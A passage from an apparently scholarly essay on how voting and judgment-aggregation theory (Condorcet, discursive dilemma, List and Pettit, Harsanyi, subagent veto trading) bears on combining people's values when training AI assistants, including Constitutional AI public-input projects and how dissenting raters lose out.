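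Theorem 4 in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper extends Condorcet's result to several linked questions whose answers can take many values. It covers the median rule, which is the same as majority voting when the answers are yes or no. Suppose people are independent and equally reliable, and on every question each has a less than even chance of overestimating the answer and a less than even chance of underestimating it. Then, as the group grows, the chance that the median is correct rises toward certainty, and the chance that the group's answers contradict each other approaches zero.

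Dietrich and List call these assumptions "very unrealistic". They can relax equal reliability fairly easily, since people only need to be competent on average. The other assumptions are harder to defend, because people share evidence, which is sometimes misleading, and talk to each other. Their Theorem 5 therefore assumes only that people tend to be competent. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy has a ceiling. For example, suppose everyone is 70% reliable in nine cases out of ten and 30% reliable in the tenth, where a false story has spread. As the group grows, its accuracy will approach 90% but never exceed it.

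### When the dispute is about values

A reliability of 0.7 only makes sense for a question that has a right answer. Whether the information is lawful is mostly a question of that kind. Whether it is harmful is partly a prediction about how many overdoses the answer would cause or prevent, and partly a judgment about how much risk is acceptable to help worried parents. It isn't obvious what being right 70% of the time would mean for that judgment.

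Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some cases the right decision is just whatever a legitimate procedure produces. But they point out that people who lose a vote often accept the decision as legitimate and still think it was wrong. If that complaint can be justified, there is a correct answer for the group to find. This is a reasonable argument that moral questions can have better and worse answers, but it doesn't establish how reliably people find them. If people are right less than half the time on some moral question, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and larger groups are more likely to be wrong.

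*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* includes evidence and authority among its models of what annotators provide. If their judgments are evidence, the company should choose the procedure that makes the fewest serious mistakes. If annotators have authority, the right procedure depends on what that authority entitles them to. Those entitled to decide what the assistant does can object to a premise-based vote that overrules four of the seven annotators, while those entitled to reasons they can challenge can object to a conclusion-based vote because it gives none.

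Pettit, List's co-author, has argued for the second entitlement. As Bovens and Rabinowicz explain the argument, voting on reasons makes them public, so citizens can contest a decision by questioning its premises. This helps dissenters in particular. After a premise-based vote, the harm objectors know they lost because the group thinks the information is harmless, and they can look for evidence that it isn't.

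### Misreporting reasons

People who want the assistant to refuse can't do better than to vote for refusal in a conclusion-based vote, but in a premise-based vote they can sometimes gain by misreporting their view of a premise. Suppose the only sources are one permissive source, one harm objector and one legal objector. If they all vote honestly, the assistant gives the information. But if the harm objector falsely says that giving it is unlawful, *p* loses by two to one and the assistant refuses. With the original seven sources, both harm objectors would have to lie, which would reduce support for *p* from five to three.

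The group would then officially hold that the information is unlawful, though five of its seven members believe it is lawful. If the company used that verdict to settle other questions, the false reason would affect those decisions too.

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) distinguishes the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do so, which depends on what people care about. People who care only about the group's judgments on the reasons have no incentive to misreport when the group votes on reasons. For people who care only about the conclusion, Dietrich and List proved that voting on reasons and voting on conclusions are strategically equivalent. This means that both procedures have an equilibrium, where nobody could do better by voting differently, that leads to the same conclusion.

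Among the seven sources, for instance, each of the four objectors would vote against both reasons. Both would then fail four to three, and the assistant would refuse, just as in a conclusion-based vote. The majority gets its way on *r* only by misstating its views on the reasons, and would lose if it answered honestly.

Two theorems in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper show how general the problem is. Under Theorem 2, any rule that accepts every combination of consistent judgments and can never be manipulated must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Without independence, the verdict on *r* can depend on what people say about *p*, so someone can sometimes change the verdict on *r* by lying about *p*. Averaging shows why monotonicity matters. If three people estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 30, the average is 20, but the third person can raise it to 30 by reporting 60, while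 the median would stay at 20.

Theorem 3 combines this with the impossibility theorem. When three or more questions are linked, no rule that accepts every combination can at once treat people equally, treat opposing camps neutrally, always reach complete and consistent judgments, and be immune to manipulation. Conclusion-based voting avoids manipulation by leaving the reasons undecided.

An opportunity to manipulate a vote is of little use to someone who doesn't know how others will vote. Paid raters who see isolated comparisons usually don't know this, but an organised group in a public consultation might. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that citizens help write and revise the principles for national AI models, with Denmark as its main example. In its simulations, the constitution stayed stable even if half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided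 that people of good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding committee.

Much depends on that proviso, and it leaves open how a real committee would recognise bad faith. A sincere objector, an objector who exaggerates and a saboteur can all submit the same ballot, so a committee that screens out saboteurs may exclude honest dissenters too.

### The order of the questions

A group can also decide the questions one at a time and let earlier decisions bind later ones. Under the premise-based procedure it decides *r* last, and under the conclusion-based procedure it decides only *r*.

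With the seven sources, any two of the questions can follow the majority, but their answers then determine the third, so the majority on whichever question comes last is always overruled. The assistant gives the information only if *r* comes last. Four of the six possible orders therefore end in refusal and two in disclosure, even though the ballots are the same.

An AI company often doesn't choose the order in which it settles questions, because it already has guidelines when it consults new people. Suppose it settled *p* and *q* while serving one country, then expands to another and asks people there about *r*, when the answer already follows from the first two verdicts. The new people are **discounted** because their votes can't change the answer, even if the company would have counted their votes equally on an open question. It could avoid this by reopening the earlier questions, but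 that would unsettle everything it has built on them.

Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the result can also depend on how finely the company divides the reasons. Suppose five people agree that the assistant should give the information if the user has a good reason to ask and the reply is safe. Two think the user is a parent and that the reply is safe because the packet prints the same limit. Two think the user is a nurse and that the reply is safe because it includes emergency advice. The fifth accepts none of these claims.

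If the group votes on the four detailed claims, each loses three to two, so the assistant refuses. If it votes on whether the user has a good reason and whether the reply is safe, both pass four to one, so the assistant gives the information. Four of the five members wanted the assistant to give the information, so voting on the detailed claims overrules the majority.

These examples fit the rival hypothesis because the loser changes with the order or the level of detail, even though the demand for consistency stays the same.

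### Which procedure people prefer

In the 2007 paper *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon tested which procedure ordinary people favour. The 1,092 participants read about seven administrators deciding whether an employee was both young and trilingual, as a new position required. Four thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought both.

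Some participants read that the position was much coveted, and others that nobody wanted it. For some, Bonnefon also replaced "trilingual" with strong management experience, which rarely goes with being young. Participants then indicated on a five-point scale which procedure they agreed with more. These are the percentages who preferred separate votes on the two criteria:

| | Criteria that often go together | Criteria that rarely go together |
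|---|---|---|
| Position nobody wanted | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

Separate votes would move the employee to the new position, so participants liked separate votes more when the move was good for the employee. Participants generally found a single vote on the overall profile simpler, and simplicity mattered more to their preferences than the other factors did. Their simplicity ratings accounted for about 16% of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5% for the desirability of the position and 0.5% for the compatibility of the criteria.

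Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch procedures. In the first experiment, 260 people saw a table of seven experts' judgments, with the same pattern of votes, on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated". Later they saw the same table with "incompetent" and "unmotivated". With the positive words, 61% endorsed the result of separate votes, that the employee was competent and motivated. With the negative words, only 45% endorsed the result of separate votes.

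The second experiment, with 244 other people, used "or" instead of "and". 57% followed the single overall vote when the wording was positive, and 44% did when it was negative. In both experiments, the wording moved people towards the verdict that was kinder to the employee. The positive version always came first, so the order might have affected the results, though Bonnefon thinks this is unlikely.

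A company that shows the public a disputed case and then asks them to choose a procedure may therefore mostly learn which outcome they prefer. It would do better to settle the procedure first.

The participants in these experiments were judging other people's votes, so the results don't show how people react to losing a vote themselves. Bonnefon's 2009 paper describes an experiment by Kameda (1991) that comes closer to testing this. People who had reached a different verdict from their group agreed more with the final result, and changed their minds more, when the group had discussed the separate points than when it had discussed the overall verdict.

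People who stop objecting after a vote on each reason may have heard good arguments. But it may also be harder to keep objecting after losing point by point, which would be closer to silencing. Voting only on the conclusion at least lets people keep unpopular reasons private.

### Public input on written principles

AI training has something like both procedures. A pairwise rating resembles a vote on a conclusion, because the rater picks a reply and the data don't record why. A vote on written principles looks more like a vote on reasons. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, the model learns from answers revised to follow a written "constitution" of such principles, and then from feedback based on the constitution instead of human ratings.

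*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes it easier for the public to understand and debate a model's values than relying on "opaque choices by crowdworkers". Pettit makes a similar argument for voting on reasons.

In 2023, Anthropic wrote a constitution with public input in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. Anthropic kept statements with broad support across the opinion groups it found and left out those that divided the groups. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own.

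Requiring support across groups protects the smaller group from principles it strongly dislikes, but also allows that group to block a principle that most people want. And when a divisive statement is left out, users can still ask about the subject, so the model has to respond without guidance from either side's view.

OpenAI's collective alignment work in 2025 started instead from conclusions, by asking people to rank complete answers. Some of these rankings conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI turned some of the conflicts into proposed changes. It adopted some of the proposals and postponed or rejected others. OpenAI kept the final decision, so a principle could stay unchanged even if most participants disagreed with it.

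*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a forum essay, argues that public-input processes are usually superficial and can appear egalitarian without bringing meaningful change. But Beltoft and colleagues think it can be legitimate to ask for input without promising to act on it, as long as the people in charge make clear whether they are making that promise.

A more recent paper, *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), tries to recover people's reasons from their conclusions. It addresses a problem with pairwise labels, which show only the final choice even though several criteria may have gone into it. The method adds a structured debate between personas to inverse constitutional AI, in which a language model looks at people's choices and proposes principles that would explain them.

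A debate could bring out reasons that a single model would overlook, but it can't show which reasons the raters had. For the seven sources, the ratings would show only that four preferred withholding the information and three preferred giving it. All four might object because of harm, or two might object because of harm and two on legal grounds. If the debate settled on harm in the second case, it would attribute to the group a judgment that five of its seven members reject.

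### Where the comparison with voting fails

The premise-based procedure requires everyone to agree on how the reasons determine the conclusion. The seven sources agree on this, but a typical list of principles doesn't say what to do when the principles conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this omission matters. They used inverse constitutional AI to derive principles from three datasets of human choices and then tried to predict other choices from those principles.

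Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole list of principles and picked an answer. In the other, a model decided which answer each principle supported, and the answer supported by the most principles won. The two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones, agreement rose to 78%. Even then, each method matched the human choice only about 65% of the time.

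The models also differed in how they interpreted individual principles. When two models both identified a principle as applicable, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% within a single model.

When principles in a constitution conflict, as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" can, the model applying it often determines which one takes priority, and therefore which people lose out. The public may have voted on both principles without voting on how to choose between them.

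The public would probably be voting on a rule such as "give information if it is lawful and harmless", which all seven sources would accept. They disagree about whether this particular information is lawful and harmless, and the constitution leaves that to the model. The model might decide that it is both and give the information, although a majority would have refused. Nobody asked the four objectors for their judgments on *p* and *q*, so they were not outvoted. This is closer to exclusion, and the unanimous vote for the rule makes it hard to notice.

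Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording disagreements in the constitution itself, which would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would have a main wording and at least one minority wording with the same standing, and a record of who proposed each and why. The same body would draft every wording, since a separate body might write the minority's less well. Anyone could see from the record whether the same community kept ending up in the minority from one version of the constitution to the next.

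A disagreement would count as contested only if it survived informed discussion, was about values rather than facts, and came from a constituency rather than just from individuals. The harm objectors' disagreement might fail the second condition if it is really about how many overdoses the answer would cause. Disagreements raised by people with unusual combinations of views might fail the third, and according to the coherence hypothesis, these people would lose most often.

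Beltoft and colleagues also leave open what the model should do with a contested provision. It could present several positions, hand the question to a human, or follow the majority wording by default and keep the minority wording as an optional setting. With the last option, most users would get the majority wording unless the deployer had changed the setting.

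## How group agents correct their own contradictions, and what this does to members who disagree

A fixed voting rule determines in advance how to resolve conflicts between majority judgments. But long-lived organisations often find a contradiction only after they have voted, and then have to decide which earlier decisions to change. List and Pettit built a theory of group agents around this process in their 2011 book *Group Agency*.

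An agent, as List defines it, has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives the example of a robot that stands fallen bottles upright, which counts as an agent because it can cope with bottles of different sizes in different places. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child act together once, but nothing about the group settles what it would do if the child were stuck on a cliff. A company or a church has procedures that settle what it will do when the situation changes.

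An agent also needs its judgments to fit together. A company that judged its factory both safe and unsafe couldn't decide whether to run it, and no insurer could rely on its word. List and Pettit therefore require robust group rationality, meaning that the group reaches complete and consistent judgments whatever consistent views its members hold. A group that is consistent only by luck may contradict itself when its members disagree in a new way.

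This demand combines two conditions of the impossibility theorem, universal domain and collective rationality, so a group that meets it must give up one of the others. *Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) reconstructs the argument with dropping systematicity as the crucial step, which lets the group's verdict on a proposition depend on more than the votes on that proposition. List and Pettit conclude that such groups have "minds of their own".

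The theorems don't include incentives, but this argument adds one. A group that keeps contradicting itself loses other people's trust and its ability to act, so it has a reason to correct itself. That reason alone doesn't determine whose judgment the group will correct.

### The straw-vote procedure

List and Pettit describe one way for a group to do this, the straw-vote procedure:

1. The members vote on a proposition when it comes up.
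2. They check whether the result is consistent with what the group already accepts.
3. If it isn't, they list the changes that would restore consistency, which can include reversing an old verdict as well as the new one.
4. They vote on which change to make, and then move on to the next proposition.

Suppose the seven sources from the painkiller example use this procedure. The minority in each of their three votes loses only by being outvoted, and the check in step 2 overrules nobody. But the three verdicts conflict, so in step 4 one of the majorities has to give way.

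The result depends on the sources' second choices. If all four objectors care most about refusing, they can outvote the three permissive sources, whose votes then decide whether the group's official reason is law or harm. But if each pair of objectors would rather give the information than endorse a reason it thinks is false, giving the information beats refusing for either reason by five to two.

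The second vote can also fail to produce a winner, as Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, points out. Suppose the sources rank the possible changes like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 permissive sources | Give the information | Call it unlawful | Call it harmful |
| 2 harm objectors | Call it harmful | Give the information | Call it unlawful |
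| 2 legal objectors | Call it unlawful | Call it harmful | Give the information |

Giving the information beats calling it unlawful by five to two, calling it unlawful beats calling it harmful by five to two, and calling it harmful beats giving the information by four to three. This is a Condorcet cycle. If the members vote on two options and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can decide who gives way by choosing the order.

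List and Pettit treat the premise-based procedure as one option among several, though many readers believe it is their default. Gaus (2012), in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, finds "general though qualified support" for it in their book. That procedure always resolves a contradiction by overriding the majority on the conclusion. In the straw-vote procedure, the members can instead go back and reject one of the reasons for a conclusion they find unacceptable. This gives the four objectors a chance they would not have under the premise-based procedure, at least if they can agree on which reason to reject.

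After a group corrects a contradiction, some members have to act on a judgment they voted against. Pettit argues that a group agent can exist only if its members intentionally go along with what it requires of them, though they needn't do so willingly. His example is a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation.

Going along in this sense doesn't require anyone to change their mind or stop complaining. A harm objector who has been outvoted could help run an assistant that gives the information and still argue at every meeting that it shouldn't. The group would start silencing members if it punished them for raising the matter again, which it might be tempted to do if every objection meant another round of votes.

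### Whether groups need to be this consistent

Gaus objected that List and Pettit demand too much rationality from groups. They replied that the demand can vary with how diverse the members are. A board of people who think alike only needs a procedure that works for the few patterns of opinion it is likely to have, whereas a parliament needs one that works for almost any pattern.

This seems right, but it also means that a group can make consistency easier by becoming less diverse. It could recruit people who agree with each other, which would exclude dissenters before the first vote.

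Alexander and Morley found recruitment of this kind at the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for companies in more than a hundred countries. They interviewed 21 people between 2009 and 2016, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. Two people, one of them a member himself, hand-picked all fourteen members of the first board. A former member wrote that the two chose people who could work well together, believed in the board's mission and were "by and large of like mind".

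So dissenters were probably missing from the start, but the founders' reasons had to do with getting along and reforming accounting, and they don't seem to have been worried about contradictions. Even with this selection, the board still split. Some members wanted to value assets and debts at current market prices, and their opponents called them "space cadets". The "dinosaurs" preferred other methods.

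It didn't produce consistency either. The board withdrew a proposed rule partly because its definition of "liability" conflicted with the board's own framework, but left in force another rule with a very similar definition. Alexander and Morley blame the difficulty of thinking through many pages of regulation. Their study covers only one board, and they found many of their interviewees through earlier ones, but it shows that a powerful group agent can leave a contradiction in place for years.

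Alexander and Morley still accept that groups should aim for consistency. They are less sure about completeness, since a group can sensibly postpone a hard decision in the hope that it will become unnecessary. A group that can leave more questions open has to overrule fewer majorities.

Flanagan goes further and argues that group agency isn't fully rational. We can learn what a person intends by asking, without knowing what is happening in their brain. A group can't testify in this way, so we can only identify its intention through a rule, such as "the court intends what most of its judges vote for". No rule short of dictatorship guarantees consistency, so some genuine group intentions will conflict with the group's beliefs. Flanagan notes that when a court's majority judgments conflict, the judges don't hold another vote on which one to revise.

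One possible reply comes from Pettit's account of how a group gets a voice. Members can authorise a spokesperson, or construct a voice through their procedures, and agree to be guided by that voice. Outsiders can then learn the group's position from what it publicly commits itself to, even if they don't know how anyone voted. This works for a company that signs contracts, but less well for a court whose only official statements are its judges' votes and opinions.

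If Flanagan is right, human groups can function without correcting every contradiction, so the coherence hypothesis is weaker for them. Members who disagree would then face less pressure from the need for coherence than List and Pettit's theory suggests.

### Members who control the correction

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) accepts that majority judgments can conflict but denies that groups have minds that resolve the conflict. Individuals resolve it by choosing what goes on the agenda and by voting strategically. If enough members misreport their view of a premise to block a conclusion, the group can reject a premise that every member believes, which makes no sense if the group is seen as a single mind gathering information.

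List and Pettit recognise that members can vote strategically, but they don't think this undermines their theory. List argues that we have a provisional reason to treat a group as a real agent if we can't explain its behaviour well without doing so, as when economists model firms. A group whose members vote strategically could still meet this test.

Moen also infers the members' preferences from the result, which weakens the explanation. If the group rejects a conclusion, Moen can suppose that whoever set the agenda cared about that conclusion, and if the group accepts it, that they cared about one of the premises. Because the explanation fits either result, it needs independent evidence of what people wanted.

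Still, whether the group has a mind may not matter much to someone on the losing side. Moen's argument draws attention to the people who decide which verdicts the group will reconsider, who have a lot of power in a straw vote. The procedure also makes strategic voting easier, because members have seen the earlier results when they choose a correction and know which votes would make a difference.

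### Dissent in real groups

In 1951 the psychologist Stanley Schachter published an experiment on how groups treat someone who won't agree with them. Student clubs discussed what to do with a juvenile delinquent. Schachter planted three people in each club: one who held the group's usual opinion, one who started at the opposite extreme and came round, and one who stayed at that extreme throughout. Afterwards the members tended to reject the person who had held out, but not the one who had come round. Replications have given more mixed results.

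The clubs were discussing a single question, so the dissenter couldn't have made the group's judgments logically inconsistent. If members penalise dissent even then, the need for consistency can't fully explain why groups put pressure on dissenters.

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, studied groups with much more at stake. They wanted to know why judges on US federal courts sometimes vote with the majority even though they disagree, which they call dissent aversion. Their explanation is that dissenting costs a judge more than it gains:

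- A judge who dissents usually has to write a separate opinion.
- The majority has more work too. In a sample of 1,025 published appeal court opinions from 1989 to 1991, a dissent made the majority opinion about 20% longer.
- Colleagues who resent the extra work or the criticism may be less willing to support the dissenter in later cases.
- Later opinions rarely cite dissents, so the dissenter gains little influence.

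If this is right, dissents should be rarer on courts with more cases per judge and on courts with fewer judges, where the same people sit together more often. Dissents should be more common where judges differ more in ideology. Epstein and colleagues found all three patterns in the appeal courts.

At least one justice dissented in 62% of the Supreme Court cases they sampled. In the appeal courts, there were dissents in 7.8% of the published opinions they sampled and in 2.6% of all cases decided on the merits between 1990 and 2007. A Supreme Court justice writes 8 to 10 majority opinions a year, while an appeal judge signs 54 opinions on average.

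The comparison is complicated by court size, because the Supreme Court has nine justices while an appeal panel usually has three judges, and more judges means more chances to disagree. If each judge independently had a 90% chance of favouring the same side, three judges would disagree in 27% of cases and nine in 61%. Size alone would then more than double the rate, but that is still well short of the eightfold gap between 7.8% and 62%.

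But the Supreme Court also hears harder cases, and Epstein and colleagues say the ordinary legal materials don't settle many of them. If appeal judges each had a 97% chance of favouring the same side, a panel of three would disagree only about 9% of the time, even if no judge held back a dissent. The differences among the appeal courts are therefore better evidence of dissent aversion than the gap between them and the Supreme Court.

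Dissent aversion could hide a lot of disagreement. In one calculation, a court has ten judges appointed by Republican presidents and two appointed by Democratic presidents. If each judge voted independently, the Republican appointees would vote for the conservative side 70% of the time and the Democratic appointees 30%. If judges never dissented, the two Democratic appointees would vote for the conservative side 63% of the time. Anyone reading the record would think they mostly agreed with their colleagues. This would be **silencing**, but the real effect must be smaller because judges do sometimes dissent.

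Votes on the Supreme Court also tend to move towards the majority. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of the 1969–1985 terms which found that at least one justice switched sides between the first vote and the published decision in 36.6% of cases. Justice White moved to the majority 22.5% of the time when he started in the minority, but moved to the minority only 3.3% of the time when he started in the majority. Good arguments may have caused some of these switches, but we can't tell from the votes how many.

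The same burdens can help a dissenter. If one judge on a panel feels strongly and the other two are only mildly opposed, the other two may give in to avoid having to answer a dissent. Epstein and colleagues think this helps explain why panels with judges appointed by presidents of both parties decide politically controversial cases differently from single-party panels. This pressure hurts people with mild objections most and can give stubborn people more than their share of influence.

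### Workload, good relations and consistency

Heavy workloads and the wish to get along could both lead judges to hold back dissents. The Supreme Court has far more dissents than the appeal courts, even though its justices sit together in every case, which suggests that the wish to get along isn't the main reason. Epstein and colleagues also found no apparent link between how often the justices dissented and how well they got along in different periods. They suggest that a dissent mainly annoys colleagues who are short of time.

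Judge Douglas Ginsburg raised a similar doubt in *The Behavior of Federal Judges A View from the DC Circuit* (2015), a review of the three authors' later book. Ginsburg's court, the D.C. Circuit, had been "very collegial" for 20 years, yet its dissent rate of 4.6% was the second highest of the twelve courts in the book. *Judge Ginsburg on High Number of Dissents on the D.C. Circuit*, a blog post by Blackman (2013), attributes the dissents to two judges, Mikva and Wald. On a small court, one or two judges who don't mind dissenting could easily affect the dissent rate more than collegiality does.

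The need for consistency seems to play a smaller part. A dissent doesn't make a court contradict itself, because the majority opinion states the court's position even when a judge publishes an objection. Courts can therefore act as single agents while keeping a public record of who disagreed and why.

Consistency over time may matter more. Epstein and colleagues argue that busy courts are less willing to reconsider their precedents, partly because following them saves work and makes the law more predictable. A dissenter then has less hope of changing the law later, and so less reason to write a dissent. But even here, the court's workload makes it reluctant to reconsider. A court with the same commitment to consistency and more time could reconsider its precedents more often.

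These studies show that human groups can pressure dissenters, but they provide little evidence that the demand for consistency is the main cause. A test of the coherence hypothesis would need to tighten that demand while holding workload and personal relations fixed, and none of the studies did this.

### What carries over to AI

List points out that members of a group agent can keep disagreeing, and even fight for power, while the group still acts as one agent. A company's directors can resign, leak their objections, or persuade their colleagues to change course.

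A trained model has no members in this sense. The people who rated its answers have usually finished their work before anyone uses it, and they can't resign from it or argue with it. Pettit contrasts human groups, which need their members to go along with what the group does, with animals, whose cells have no say. Raters can refuse to rate, but once they have handed in their ratings, the model works without their cooperation and their objections can't stop it.

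The need for consistency does carry over. Users rely on an assistant to treat similar requests alike, just as a bank relies on a company to keep its commitments. When an AI company discovers that its guidelines conflict, it can follow the same steps as a group holding a straw vote, but it doesn't have to let the raters vote on the correction. The harm objectors might never learn that the company reversed their judgment.

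The social drawbacks of dissent mostly don't apply to the model. It has no colleagues to annoy (language models that discuss a question with each other are a different case), and an unusual rating doesn't make more work for it. But raters also lack the leverage of a determined judge, who can win a concession by threatening to dissent. A rater who picks one of two answers can't even show how strongly they feel.

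Raters can still face the kind of pressure that Epstein and colleagues describe. If a company pays them per task and asks them to justify any answer that differs from the majority's, disagreeing takes them longer and gains them nothing. Some will probably give the expected answer, and their agreement will look sincere in the training data.

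## Bargaining between value sources: lost vetoes and shifting weights

Raters who have submitted their ratings have nothing left to bargain with. Value sources have more power if they negotiate terms before anyone builds the system and any of them can refuse. Even this veto may not protect dissenters, because sources can have good reasons to give it up or to accept a deal that later takes away most of their influence.

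### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell reject an argument that Wentworth made four years earlier in *Why Subagents?*. The earlier essay disputed a common claim in the theory of rational agents, that a system can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Wentworth's counterexample was a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees to it.

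Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings like this:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for mushroom, so the pair keeps whichever of the two it already has. This is a gap in the pair's preferences, and there is another between anchovy and pepperoni.

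A gap in the pair's preferences differs from indifference. If the pair valued mushroom and anchovy equally, and anchovy and pepperoni equally, it would also have to value mushroom and pepperoni equally. But both John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so no utility function fits their joint choices.

Still, nobody can exploit them. The standard trick is to sell someone a series of swaps, each for a small fee, that ends with the pizza they started with. John and David accept a swap only if both of them gain, so no series of swaps can bring them back to where they started. Wentworth concluded that any system with gaps that nobody can exploit could be viewed as a committee of this kind.

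This would be good for dissenters, since a system could protect itself from exploitation without overruling anyone. But it would often get stuck, much like a group that requires unanimity.

### Trading the vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell now think that the members would do better to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. That makes 64 equally likely sequences of offers. Before the first one, they sign a contract:

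1. John gives up the right to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy.
2. A random draw decides, once and for all, whether David gives up the right to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

They set the odds of the draw so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. With these offers, David has to give up the veto with a probability of two-thirds. This is how often they end up with each pizza, on average, out of 64:

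| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 |

The contract only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both prefer, and each expects to gain 3/64 of a point of utility.

But they gain only on average. No sequence of offers leads to mushroom without the contract and pepperoni with it. With the contract, John gets anchovy instead of mushroom in some sequences, and David gets pepperoni instead of anchovy in others. Whenever the contract changes the pizza, one of them likes the result less.

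The draw can also leave John worse off than if they had never signed. If David keeps the veto, John's expected utility is 202/64 instead of 207/64. John would then want to back out, so the contract works only if it is binding.

David and John did not need the draw in this example. If both gave up their vetoes for certain, David would expect to gain 1/64 and John 7/64. The draw splits the gain evenly here, and in other cases it is needed to keep one member from ending up worse off.

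It would be odd to call John suppressed for having to eat anchovy under a contract he signed. A veto also gives members more power than an equal vote would, because any one of them can block everyone else.

But Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or the training process might fill the gaps instead of the members. John's consent would then be unnecessary, and members would no longer all have to expect to gain. A training process that rewarded only the system's total score could fill every gap in David's favour. This would be a real source of pressure, but nobody has yet shown that training does this to value sources.

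### Whether the gaps have to be filled

Wentworth and Lorell offer their argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. Bargaining can break down, and the members may disagree about which offers are coming. If John thinks nobody will ever offer pepperoni, he will see the contract as replacing mushroom with anchovy, and no odds will make it attractive to him. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people with different beliefs can also make bets or buy insurance, which might still make a deal possible.

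The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*, which argues that none of the theorems usually cited in this debate state that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy (one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed). According to *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, getting from "nobody can exploit it" to "it has a utility function" requires the extra assumption that the system never passes up a guaranteed gain.

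Thornley thinks an agent can avoid passing up gains and still keep its gaps by comparing whole sequences of trades and rejecting a sequence only if another is at least as good on every member's utility function and better on at least one. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they should make both swaps, and neither has to give up a veto permanently.

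Usually they won't know what the next offer will be. John values pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1, so if they have mushroom, he should accept anchovy only if there is at least an even chance of swapping it for pepperoni later. If the chance is lower, he will refuse, and they may miss a gain that a contract signed at the start would have secured.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule for choosing among plans. An agent that follows it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even though its preferences have gaps. Wentworth objected that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences had no gaps. Petersen replied that the agent could pick a different plan if it faced the same choice again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a fixed preference.

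Petersen also pointed out that *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is about a single agent with gaps in its preferences, not a group whose members can make deals. For a group, Petersen thought collusion would be the major initial hurdle. Since value sources are separate people or groups, the incentive to trade vetoes applies to them more directly than to Petersen's agent.

The contract would also improve the odds for a single agent with the gaps John and David have as a pair, but in each sequence where it changed the pizza, the agent would have no preference between the old pizza and the new one. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that better odds are enough to make the gamble rationally required. Others think the agent may turn it down, since doing so would never leave it with a pizza it likes less than the one the contract would have given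 it. John and David don't need to settle this, because neither has gaps individually and both expect to gain.

### Adding up utilities

If the sources do trade away all the gaps, the system ends up with a single utility function. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows what that function has to look like. Suppose every source ranks gambles by expected utility, the system does too, and they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the system is indifferent between two gambles whenever every source is. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the sources' utilities:

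*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + …

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) emphasises that the weights are the same in every situation. But the theorem doesn't determine what they are, and ruling out weights of zero requires a further condition. A system that gives every source the same weight is as coherent as one that ignores all but one source. This fits the rival hypothesis that dissenters lose because of the chosen rule.

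### When the sources make different predictions

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights can be a bad deal for everyone when the sources have different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

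If they split the cake, each gets 20. But both would rather have the robot give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights won't do this. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and if it is outside that range, the same person always gets all of it. (Ties at the boundaries don't help.)

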